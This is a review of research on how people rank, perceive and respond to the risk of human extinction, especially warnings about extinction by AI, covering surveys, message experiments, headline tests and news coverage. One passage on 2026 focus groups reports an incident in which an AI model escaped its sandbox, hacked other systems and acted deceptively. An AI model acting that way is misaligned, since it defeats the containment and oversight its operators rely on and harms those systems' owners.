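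### How high people rank the prevention of extinction

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) measured priority directly in later surveys, reported in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. In two American samples, 69% and 66% thought extinction would be bad, as did 70% in a Chinese sample, slightly lower shares than in the earlier study. Between 6% and 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither.

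When the American participants in one survey considered extinction by itself, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". A different American sample ranked it against seven other issues, and it came sixth:

| Issue | Average rank (1 = most important) |
|---|---|
| Healthcare | 2.63 |
| Poverty | 2.84 |
| Education | 3.45 |
| Homelessness | 4.18 |
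| Law and order | 5.05 |
| Human extinction | 5.32 |
| Transportation | 5.86 |
| Car crashes | 6.67 |

Participants were sharply divided over extinction, which the average does not show. The ranks for extinction had a standard deviation of 2.73, the largest of any issue. Ranks spread evenly from first to eighth would have had a standard deviation of only 2.29, so many people must have put extinction at or near the top and many others at or near the bottom.

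Hopelessness doesn't explain the low average very well. In the survey that asked about extinction by itself, 92% said that humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly. Most people also didn't think extinction was almost impossible. The median estimate of its chance this century was 5% among Americans and 15% among Chinese respondents.

But people think the risk of extinction would have to be high to deserve the very highest priority. When Coleman and colleagues asked how high, the median answer was a 30% chance this century in the United States and 40% in China. Even the median American estimate of the actual risk, 5%, would mean about 400 million expected deaths.

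One experiment tried to make the scale of extinction clearer, and so lower the probability at which people would make it the highest priority, by comparing it with a smaller disaster. Before answering the question about extinction, half of 1,000 Americans considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people, and said how likely it would have to be to become the highest priority. The comparison lowered the median probability that they required for extinction from 20% to 9.5%.

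Their priorities hardly changed. On a scale from −3 (strongly prioritise a current issue such as education) to +3 (strongly prioritise reducing the risk of extinction), the average was 0.64 with the city question and 0.54 without it. This difference, 0.07 standard deviations, could easily be due to chance.

In a further experiment with 568 Americans, researchers taught half of them to multiply the probability of an event by the size of its consequences. The training took 10 to 15 minutes, and 85% of the trainees got at least two of three practice problems right. It made no difference to their priorities either, but it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%, which works against the effect the researchers had hoped for.

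These results count against the idea that people rank extinction by calculating the stakes. Coleman and colleagues suggest that priorities may be relatively fixed, but the difference between their two control groups gives some reason to doubt this. People who didn't receive the city question averaged 0.54, slightly in favour of preventing extinction, while those who didn't receive the training averaged −0.68, in favour of current issues. Both groups came from the same survey platform, two months apart. The group that favoured preventing extinction had just read about a danger that would kill everyone on Earth, which may have influenced their answers. The samples might also have differed by chance, but the gap of 1.2 points is far larger than the effect of either experiment.

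The surveys don't show to what extent people care more about those alive today. Someone who ranks healthcare first may believe that extinction would be far worse than poor hospitals and still think that people who are ill now have a stronger claim to be helped.

### The same harm with a different cause

In four experiments reported in *Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards* (Siegrist and Sütterlin, 2014), participants judged the same harm, such as the number of birds killed in an oil spill, to be worse when humans caused it than when nature did. Participants also rated nuclear power more negatively than solar power after receiving identical information about the risks.

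The researchers attribute this to the affect heuristic, a tendency to judge things by the feelings they arouse. Participants' feelings statistically accounted for the entire effect of a human cause. However, as with Slovic's ratings of dread, people's feelings about an oil spill and their opinions of it may measure nearly the same thing.

An earlier study, *Hoeveel is de zeehond ons waard?* ("How much is the seal worth to us?") (Bulte and de Zeeuw, 2002), measured the difference in money, using a representative panel of Dutch households. Each respondent read about one threat to the seals of the Wadden Sea (a virus, climate change, or drilling for oil and gas) and said whether they would pay a stated amount to prevent it. The amounts ranged from 10 to 120 guilders, which let the researchers estimate how much people in each group would pay on average.

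In *The effect of varying the causes of environmental problems*, Bulte, de Zeeuw and colleagues (2004) found that people would pay 34 guilders more to save seals from climate change than from a virus, and 68 guilders (about €31) more to save them from drilling. The seals would die in each case, so the respondents must have been paying partly to prevent a wrong. The researchers call this the outrage effect. They found no support for a separate hypothesis about moral responsibility.

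Drilling provoked more outrage than climate change, although humans cause both, and this difference may help predict how people would react to runaway technology. The Dutch researchers point out that nearly everyone contributes to climate change, whereas a small group is responsible for drilling and profits from it. An AI system that a few companies build for profit seems more like drilling. If people react to it in the same way, they should find deaths from AI more outrageous than deaths from climate change, even if it makes no difference to them that the AI acts on its own.

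The payments were hypothetical, and people offer more when they don't have to pay. Respondents offered about 40 guilders less when asked to imagine that the money was really gone, or when warned that their answers might lead to higher taxes.

In *Would you rather be injured by lightning or a downed power line?*, Rudski, Osei and colleagues (2011) asked 185 people, mostly American students, to compare ten pairs of equally severe misfortunes. In every pair, more people preferred the natural version. For example, 125 would rather break a leg in a hiking accident, and 30 in a car accident. When a town had to evacuate, 111 thought it was worse if the cause was a power plant accident, and 16 thought it was worse if it was a volcano.

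People didn't always find the artificial danger scarier. Lightning scared 127 participants more than a fallen power line did, while 27 found the power line scarier, yet participants preferred lightning by 86 to 28. Cancer from smoking was less scary than cancer from inherited genes. Many of the pairs also differ in more than their cause. For example, a person who stabs somebody usually plans to injure them, unlike a dog that bites. Every participant also saw both versions side by side, which may have drawn attention to a difference that people would ignore if they read only one.

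The Dutch and American studies agree with the four experiments on human and natural hazards, but they came earlier and used different methods, so they are not replications.

### When a human cause makes people care less

Judging a disaster to be worse doesn't always make people more willing to help. In *Donating to disaster victims*, Zagefka, Noor and colleagues (2011) had 76 visitors at university open days read about a storm that flooded a fictional island and left the islanders facing famine. In one version, well-built dams gave way because the storm was unusually strong. In the other, the dams were weak because officials had stolen some of the construction money.

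Willingness to donate averaged 5.31 out of 7 for the natural disaster and 4.55 when officials were at fault, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Three further studies, one comparing the 2004 Asian tsunami with the crisis in Darfur, also found more support for victims of natural disasters. Donors tended to blame victims of human-caused disasters more and to think they were doing less to help themselves.

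Politics can have a similar effect when naming a human cause starts an argument about whether that cause is real. In *Climate Change and Disasters*, Chapman and Lickel (2016) gave 211 people an article about a famine caused by drought. When the article blamed climate change for the drought, climate change sceptics found stronger justifications for withholding aid.

A person can be outraged by a disaster but reluctant to help its victims, condemning the officials who stole the money while preferring to donate elsewhere. Human extinction would leave no outsiders to donate, because everyone would be a victim. But people could still blame humanity as a whole. Yudkowsky remarked that people wonder whether the species deserves to survive, which may be an example of such blame. A self-inflicted extinction would give them more reason to wonder.

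How people respond to human causes may also depend on their view of nature. Siegrist and Berthold (2024), in *The lasting effect of the Romantic view of nature*, surveyed 531 Germans about statements such as "What comes from nature cannot be bad in principle". People who agreed more with such statements tended to see greater risk in artificial hazards (preservatives, sweeteners, genetically modified food and pesticides), and this link was stronger than the one for natural hazards such as lightning and falls in the mountains. People might worry about food additives for many reasons besides their human origin, so this survey is weaker evidence about causes than the experiments are.

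### Changing the cause of extinction itself

All these experiments on causes involved harms far smaller than extinction. To apply them to extinction, we have to assume that people react to human extinction as they do to dead birds or a broken leg. The effect may well go in the same direction for extinction, but we don't know how large it would be.

The surveys of extinction can't fill the gap, because their questions were about extinction in general. Coleman and colleagues listed nuclear war, an asteroid, advanced AI and an engineered pandemic as examples in the same question, and they recommend that future studies compare a general question like theirs with questions about a single cause. *The End of the World*, an undated project description from Oregon Research Institute, proposes to study public responses to both extinction and the catastrophes that might cause it.

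A study comparing causes of extinction would have to keep more than the death toll constant. A nuclear war could kill slowly through hunger, while an asteroid might kill many people at once, and Coleman and colleagues found that people consider a painful extinction worse than a painless one. People also find some causes more believable than others. To isolate the effect of runaway technology, researchers could describe the same machine killing everyone in the same way, and change only whether somebody ordered it to, it malfunctioned, or it pursued a goal after its makers had lost control.

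They would also need a scale that leaves room for higher ratings. In the preliminary American survey, extinction with no stated cause averaged 5.6 out of 7 for badness, and many people must have chosen the maximum. Someone who gives extinction by asteroid a 7 cannot rate extinction by machine as worse.

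## Experiments with messages about extinction by AI

Since 2024, researchers and campaigners have tested how people respond to warnings that AI could cause human extinction. Most measure how concerned people are, or what they say they would do about the danger. Participants read whatever the researchers give them, so the tests can't show how many would have chosen to read the same warning in a newspaper.

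### The distraction hypothesis

According to the distraction hypothesis, warnings about extinction draw attention away from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions, false information and lost jobs. The editors of *Nature* took this view in June 2023. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a passage in which they wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and called for serious discussion of actual risks instead. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender also argued for concentrating on present harm in *Scientific American* that year, and complained that too much research on AI comes from company laboratories or from academics with industry funding.

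These critics call extinction by AI speculative, whereas researchers have documented the present harms. They also think talk of powerful future machines suits technology companies. In 2016, Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo had raised the related concern in *Nature* that misguided fears about AI could divert resources.

The hypothesis resembles the idea of a limited pool of worry, applied to the dangers of a single technology. If people respond as they did in Sisco and colleagues' pandemic study, warnings about extinction might draw attention away from present harms without making people less worried about them.

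### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested how messages about existential risk from AI affect worry. The two political scientists ran three preregistered online experiments between February and June 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some read five headlines, each with an opening text, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in style.

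Participants then rated statements about existential harm, present harm and benefits. The first experiment measured what it called capability by asking how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how likely a problem is with how serious it would be, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third experiment used all three measures.

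The table shows how reading the catastrophe headlines changed the average rating.

| Rating | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause present harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
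| Likelihood of present harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the increases of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.18 remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing many hypotheses. All three are small, and the largest is 7% of the distance between the bottom and top of a five-point scale.

If the headlines had distracted people from present harm, their ratings of it would have fallen. The only drop was 0.42 points for impact in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance (adjusted p = 0.051). In the third experiment, which was larger, with 4,800 people, the impact rating rose slightly. The published p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for that change, so the headlines may still have lowered the perceived impact of present harm, but probably by no more than 0.2 points out of ten.

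This is strong evidence that reading a few headlines about extinction doesn't make people care less about bias or jobs. The experiments did not test whether such warnings push other subjects off front pages or out of legislative hearings, where space and time are limited. Crawford and Calo's concern about resources could still be justified.

Participants in the third experiment rated AI as less capable of causing existential harm than present harm, and less likely to cause it. A caption in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* says that "we fear for our jobs more than we fear for our survival". The ratings don't show that, because someone can think job losses are more likely and still be more afraid of extinction.

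When asked to suppose that each outcome had happened, participants rated the impact of existential harm about the same as that of present harm. Insensitivity to numbers would produce this result, and so would the rating scale, since a person who gives mass unemployment a 9 can rate human extinction only one point higher.

### Ranking messages by what people say would move them

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

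They used a technique called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each respondent saw four messages chosen at random, picked the most and the least compelling, and did this 15 times. An average message therefore appeared to each person about three times (15 × 4 ÷ 18 ≈ 3.3). The simplest way to score such choices is:

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

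If a message appears 1,000 times, and people pick it as most compelling 300 times and as least compelling 200 times, its score is +0.1. A score of zero means people picked it as most and least compelling equally often.

MaxDiff stops respondents from rating everything highly, but it only shows how messages rank against each other. The ranking could be the same whether all six themes would persuade people to contact their representatives or none would.

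Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. Respondents were more likely to pick inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk had the lowest average of all. The paper's abstract calls it the weakest theme "across all demographics", which overstates the result. Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

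Each theme had only three messages, so one poor message could lower its average considerably. The mental health theme would have scored about zero if it had not included a message from somebody describing an AI therapist that made them doubt what was real. A better-written warning about extinction might also have scored higher, although the researchers found that a message's theme generally mattered more than the tactic it used.

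The better score for messages about weapons of mass destruction suggests people don't reject a message just because it involves mass death. Perhaps a weapon is easier to picture than extinction. But those messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, and Trippenbach and colleagues think security worries at the time raised the score.

The researchers are campaigners from the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They take the risk of extinction seriously, and hope that safety tests before release, independent audits and other rules prompted by everyday harms would reduce it too, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction to come last in the poll. But they also argue at length in their paper that warnings about extinction don't work, and the poll supports their preferred strategy. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental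 evidence for their psychological explanations, including terror management theory.

Even jobs, the winning theme, may not produce much action. People in focus groups cared deeply about jobs but seldom saw the risk to their own job as a political issue. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

### Message tests in 2026

The MaxDiff survey came before the events of 2026 gave campaigners a real incident to talk about. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August, held separately for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial while they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message.

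In the first round, the script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, they no longer saw catastrophic risk as implausible fearmongering.

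This fits the availability heuristic, because the story gave people an example to recall. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script. It replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and acknowledged that the risks sound like Hollywood science fiction. That acknowledgement may also explain why participants began to mention *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Engagious didn't randomly assign people to one script or the other, and its summary gives no figures for the effect.

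The first round offers some evidence on whether people trust warnings from the people who build a technology. The heads of AI companies didn't persuade conservatives, though conservatives might react differently to an engineer who had resigned.

Participants in that round supported six policies on AI whether or not they worried about catastrophe. *The AI Safety Majority*, a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters by the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, also found wide support for oversight, from 59% to 78% depending on the question's framing. Campaigners may therefore be able to win support for safety rules without convincing people that extinction is likely. But these results don't show that voters would make the rules a priority, since agreeing with a pollster requires no trade-offs.

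Longer texts can change some opinions. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other major harms of AI. Afterwards, readers had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factors for these changes were about 147,000 and 37. They measure how much better the data fit a change than no change, not the size of the change.

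Hou and colleagues' evidence was inconclusive on whether the reading changed people's views about humans losing control of AI. They asked different questions before and after the reading, so a change in the answers could come from the difference in questions. The study also had no comparison group that answered both sets of questions without reading anything in between.

Their main experiment tested whether people react differently when a text describes AI as if it were human. The other 718 participants read neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems, with or without phrases such as "how they think". The wording made little or no difference to most opinions, including opinions about loss of control when the researchers combined the results for both technologies. This is some evidence that human-like language alone doesn't make a machine more alarming. But the articles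 were not about danger, so the experiment didn't test how people react to a machine that pursues a harmful goal.

A live event had a larger effect on some people. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard and then discussed objections with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The average rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of participants didn't change their answer.

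Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. Newcomers may have had more to learn, but they may also have felt more pressure to agree with the speaker. Everyone had chosen to attend an evening event about extinction, and there was no control group.

### Extinction, lost control and degraded futures

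No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to read about extinction, loss of control or a degraded future while keeping everything else the same. Kestin and Soares combined extinction with severe disempowerment in one question, so someone who expected humanity to survive under machine rule would have given the same answer as someone who expected everyone to die.

In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked separately about degraded futures. One question described an advanced AI that overtakes governments and imposes a form of rule most people find unacceptable, perhaps with constant surveillance, extreme poverty or a ban on religion. Another described a collapse into global anarchy, for example because people lose control of an automated food supply and starve. Respondents used sliders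 to rate how likely each outcome was in the next decade or two and how great its impact would be.

Researchers could use these descriptions in an experiment, but would have to change them first. The question about AI rule leaves open whether that rule would last, and a tyranny that falls after ten years is very different from one that lasts ten thousand. In the question about collapse, people lose control of machines and also die in huge numbers, so a high rating wouldn't show which of the two worried respondents.

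### One headline and years of debate

An experiment can show that reading headlines causes a change, because participants are assigned to headlines at random. But the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi began in February 2024, eight months after hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a widely reported statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The control group read no headlines in the experiment but may have read dozens before it, so the experiments measured the effect of reading five more.

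We can't just add up these effects either. If each set of headlines raised a person's rating by 0.28 and the effect never faded, 15 sets would take someone from the bottom of the five-point scale to the top. In practice, people forget some of what they read, hear replies to it and grow used to the subject. Repetition could also make a warning more believable. None of these experiments included a follow-up with the same people weeks later, so we can't tell a lasting change of mind from a brief reaction.

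Political loyalties can also shape how people respond over several years. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this, compared with 61% and 44% in 2026. No one could have predicted this divergence from an average effect of one reading in 2024.

### From a glance to action

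A message can attract many readers and still persuade few of them to act. Suppose 10,000 people see a headline about extinction and another 10,000 see one about jobs. If 800 people open the extinction article and 1% of them sign a petition, the petition gains eight signatures. If only 300 open the jobs article but 5% of them sign, it gains 15. A newspaper that wants readers would therefore prefer the extinction headline, even though the jobs headline would be better for a campaign that wants signatures.

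Hoes and Gilardi collected ratings after participants had finished reading, so the ratings don't measure whether people would click in the first place. Trippenbach and colleagues asked about action, but respondents only predicted what would move them to act. Such predictions can be far too high, as they were in Battiston and colleagues' petition study.

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analysed the reasons people gave for rejecting the 2023 statement by AI researchers and executives. The most common reason, given by 36%, was that other priorities mattered more, especially climate change. Another 23% mentioned that they didn't believe AI would cause extinction, and some thought it might become a threat later but wasn't one yet. All of these people had read the statement and paid it enough attention to give a reason for rejecting it.

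## What editors print, readers click and people search for

Visitors to a news website can ignore a headline, unlike participants in the message experiments, so their clicks are better evidence of what people choose to read. Many sites show different visitors different headlines for the same story, which lets researchers measure how much the wording affects clicks.

### Upworthy's headline trials

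Upworthy, an American website that started in 2012, helped pioneer clickbait. Its editors usually had to write 25 headlines for each story. They then showed the most promising ones to randomly chosen visitors and counted the clicks.

*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 22,743 of these trials from January 2013 to April 2015. The trials included about 105,000 headline versions, which appeared on screens more than 370 million times and drew about 5.7 million clicks. The researchers dropped trials with only one headline, where Upworthy was mostly testing pictures, so their estimates come from 12,448 trials.

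The researchers used a standard dictionary to count the positive and negative words in each headline. The most common negative words were "wrong", "bad" and "awful". In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word raised the click-through rate (the share of people shown a headline who click on it) by 2.3%. Each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

The 2.3% is a fraction of the existing rate. For a headline that 1% of people click on, one more negative word gives:

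1% × 1.023 = 1.023%

If 100,000 people see the headline, about 1,023 click on it instead of 1,000. Other differences in wording can change click rates far more. In one trial, two headlines for the same story, apparently about rape in the armed forces, had click-through rates of 0.92% and 0.21%.

Readers also seem to have tired of Upworthy's style. The odds of a click were about 27% lower for stories published one standard deviation later in the site's life. Robertson and colleagues suggest that the site's headlines worked best while their style was new. Headlines about the end of humanity could also attract fewer clicks as readers get used to them.

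Each trial compared headlines for the same story. The trials therefore show that negative wording got Upworthy's editors slightly more clicks, but not that readers preferred stories about catastrophes, such as human extinction, to stories about other subjects.

Matias, Munger and colleagues, who published Upworthy's records for other researchers to use, later found signs that random assignment had gone wrong between June 2013 and January 2014. The problem may affect 7,004 tests, or 22% of the total. According to the Upworthy Research Archive's *About the Archive*, the team reviewed six published studies with their authors and found that the problem had not materially changed any of the findings.

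### Fear, sadness and anger

Robertson and colleagues also examined four emotions. They expected words of fear, anger and sadness to increase clicks, and words of joy to reduce them. The table shows how the odds of a click changed when a headline had one standard deviation more of each kind of word.

| Kind of word | Change in the odds of a click |
|---|---|
| Negative words in general | +1.5% |
| Positive words in general | −0.8% |
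| Sadness | +0.7% |
| Anger | No clear effect |
| Fear | −0.7% |
| Joy | −0.9% |

As expected, sadness raised the odds of a click and joy lowered them, but fear lowered them almost as much as joy did. This counts against the common assumption that frightening headlines attract clicks. It doesn't settle how a headline about extinction would do, because that headline would probably be sad as well as frightening. In the researchers' dictionary of emotions, for example, "death" counts towards both fear and sadness.

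Moral language also reduced clicks, by about 2.4% for each standard deviation increase, and it weakened the effect of negative words. A headline that accuses AI companies of recklessness might therefore attract fewer readers than one that simply reports a danger.

Earlier research had linked fear and anger to what people share online. Robertson and colleagues point out that sharing is public, so people consider how it will make them look, while their clicks are private. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* found that people tended to share negative articles more, although the size of the effect varied by news site and platform. Among political articles, the effect was larger for those that referred to opposing political groups. A frightening article about AI could therefore reach many people through their friends even if few of them would have clicked on it on a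 news page.

Negative headlines also seem to attract more clicks when they are about an outside group. Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, reanalysed the Upworthy trials to study language about group identities. Negative language alone raised the click rate by 4.3% and identity language alone by 5.9%. Using both raised it by 9.9%, close to the sum of the two. Negativity about groups that readers don't belong to raised engagement by 14.1%, compared with 1.6% for negativity about their own groups.

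Extinction kills the members of every group, so a headline about it gives readers no rival group to dislike unless it names a culprit. Nobody is to blame for an asteroid, but companies build AI systems, and readers may well see technology executives as outsiders. If the finding applies to extinction stories, those about runaway technology or a nuclear war started by a hostile government should draw more clicks than those about natural dangers with the same death toll.

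### Evidence from other websites

Upworthy's readers were probably not typical, since they had chosen a site that advertised itself as a source of positive news. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* analysed more than 150,000 randomised headline tests on 398 news platforms and found that negative language had no effect on average. Negative language attracted readers on some platforms and put them off on others, and neither the content nor the structure of the platforms explained the difference.

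Five further experiments with 8,369 people suggest that the difference comes from what readers want. Those looking for credible news tended to see negative language as a sign of manipulation, which made them less interested. The same language could make a headline more appealing to people reading for enjoyment. A headline announcing the end of humanity might therefore do well on an entertainment site and badly in a financial newspaper.

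*Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025) found a similar pattern when it compared negative posts with other posts by news outlets on social media in six countries. Its main result, stated in the title, runs against the saying that bad news sells. In every country, negative posts drew more engagement than other posts for some outlets and less for others. The paper attributes its disagreement with Robertson and colleagues to their narrower choice of outlets. Because the outlets chose what to post, negative posts may have differed from the rest in ways besides their tone.

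The tests on 398 platforms are better evidence about news in general than the trials on Upworthy alone, so the prediction that negativity bias will make people choose stories about extinction now looks weaker.

Evidence from people's physical reactions is also mixed. Soroka, Fournier and Nir's *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news* (2019) found stronger average reactions to negative news across 17 countries. Its 1,156 volunteers watched seven BBC World News stories on a laptop, according to MinnPost's *Worldwide, humans are more responsive to negative news, study suggests* (2019). That is only about 68 people per country, which may be why some countries showed no clear effect on their own. All the stories were British-made, with captions for people who didn't speak English, so viewers might have reacted differently to their own country's news.

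Soroka and colleagues concluded that the average reaction helps to explain why so much news is negative. But people's reactions differed so widely that the researchers saw room for more positive news and doubted the newsroom rule "if it bleeds, it leads".

### How often news about AI mentions extinction

News outlets wrote about AI's effects on society far more often than about extinction. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI that national news outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify and categorize the harms each article reported, and 16,312 articles had at least one negative impact of AI. The table gives the share of those articles that mentioned each kind of risk.

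| Category | Share of articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Lost jobs, false information about elections |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Privacy, discrimination, copyright |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Emotional harm, relying on AI too much |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Sexual deepfakes, help with building weapons |
| Existential | 7.2% | The end of humanity, loss of control over AI |
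| Environmental | 1.9% | Use of energy and water |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an article could report several risks. Existential risk appeared in about 1,180 articles:

0.0724 × 16,312 ≈ 1,181

That is about 2.8% of all the articles on AI. Economic risks, such as lost jobs, appeared in 25.3% of the articles that reported harm, three and a half times as many as existential risk did.

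Extinction by AI, which is still hypothetical, got 7.2% of the articles, almost four times as many as the technology's use of energy and water. Discrimination, which AI systems already cause, got nearly twice as many as extinction. Allaham and colleagues describe existential risk as a small but not entirely insignificant part of the coverage.

The figures make it hard to argue that extinction crowded present harm out of the news during those years, but they don't measure how prominent each subject was. A front-page story about the end of humanity counts the same as an article on school software that mentions the idea once, and the researchers had no data on how many people read either.

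The sample also has gaps. The researchers found links to 163,314 suitable articles but could retrieve only 26% of them, mostly because the rest were behind paywalls or sign-up pages or had disappeared. The sample omits Latin America, and in many of the countries it covers, English-language outlets serve only part of the public.

GPT-4o also put 14.6% of harms in a plainly wrong category when the researchers compared its sorting of 1,060 harms with their own. They kept the six categories where it found at least 70% of the cases they had found, and left out six others. Existential risk ranked fifth of these six, which the model could recognise fairly well, so its rank among all the risks in the news may differ.

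Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles on harm, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning outlets. Yet by 2026, YouGov's polls found liberals more worried than conservatives, the opposite of what we would expect if coverage determined concern. Liberals may have heard about the danger elsewhere, or the coverage may have changed after October 2024.

### Extinction and degraded futures in the categories

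How often extinction seems to appear in the news depends heavily on how researchers define their categories. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) analysed 12,385 articles that reported harm from AI in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used seven categories from a database of AI risks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, none of which covers extinction alone. Extinction falls into a category for unsafe or failing AI systems, along with chatbots that break their own rules.

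That category appeared in 20.0% of the American articles and 21.4% of the Israeli ones, but we can't tell from these figures how many were about extinction. Left-leaning American outlets covering this category concentrated on what AI systems do badly, while right-leaning ones wrote about systems so capable that they could wipe out humanity or escape human control. GPT-4o sorted the harms much more accurately in this study, so the categories are more reliable, but they are less useful for measuring interest in extinction.

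Degraded futures are even harder to find in these counts. In the 27-country study, authoritarian use of AI counted as a societal risk, so an article about a permanent tyranny would probably fall in the same category as one about lost jobs. In the six-country study, the loss of human agency shared a category with relying on AI too much, and that category got the least coverage. Neither study shows whether there were thousands of articles about degraded futures or hardly any.

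Both studies looked only at news about AI, so they can't show whether runaway technology gets more coverage than other catastrophes. To find out, researchers would have to search all news for articles about the end of humanity and count them by cause, such as nuclear war, asteroids or AI. They would also need newer articles, since both samples end in October 2024.

Later evidence is more impressionistic. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) claimed that people had begun using AI for work, school and children's parties and had stopped discussing the end of the world. This claim introduced a podcast episode with Nate Soares, so the Centre had some reason to exaggerate the silence. Within six months, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic over the same subject.

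### Searches

A search takes more initiative than a click because nobody has put a headline in front of the person searching. There seem to be no published figures on how often people searched for "AI extinction" in 2026 or earlier years.

The closest available data are for broader phrases. *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Google searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" rose sharply on 5 June 2025, stayed high until 1 August, and returned the next day to their earlier pattern of steady growth. One commenter suggested that a European Commission consultation on rules for high-risk AI might have caused the rise. But the consultation opened on 6 June, a day after the rise began, and lasted six weeks, which doesn't match the drop in August.

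Public fear rarely stops overnight, so a rise in searches that starts and ends this abruptly looks more like the result of automated searches or a change in how Google processed its data. Nobody in the discussion established the cause. Even a real rise would be hard to interpret, because someone who searches for "AI risk" may be a company lawyer looking up regulations.

Google's lists of trending searches show strong interest in AI but not in extinction. Search Engine Journal reports that Google's AI assistant Gemini was the top trending search worldwide in 2025, and that the Chinese AI company Deepseek came sixth. Most of the other entries in the top ten were about sport, and none were about extinction. These lists favour searches that have grown quickly, so they would miss a subject that attracts the same number of people every year. Still, they suggest that far more people searched for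 an AI product than for a warning about AI.

### The dispute over manufactured interest

Editors can print only the warnings that people issue, and critics and campaigners disagree about why people issue them. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the best-known warning, a single sentence that compared extinction by AI with pandemics and nuclear war. According to *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025), its signatories included Bill Gates, the musician Grimes, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

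Critics such as the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argue that funders, campaigners and AI companies manufacture public interest in extinction. The 2023 statement fits this view fairly well. A campaigning organisation arranged it, the text was short enough for any newspaper to print in full, and its famous signatories made it news. The companies also stood to gain if people concluded that such a dangerous product must be very powerful, or if governments imposed rules that smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow.

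This kind of suspicion has lasted. In September 2026, the Daily Wire opinion piece *Only a few people win from AI hysteria. Everyone else loses* treated the warnings of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, as a pitch for government regulation.

Coxon had anticipated the charge. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote, adding that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press but express fear in private (Washington Times, 2026). If he is right, companies are hiding some of the fear rather than advertising it. He is only one witness to private conversations, but internal messages could confirm or refute his claim.

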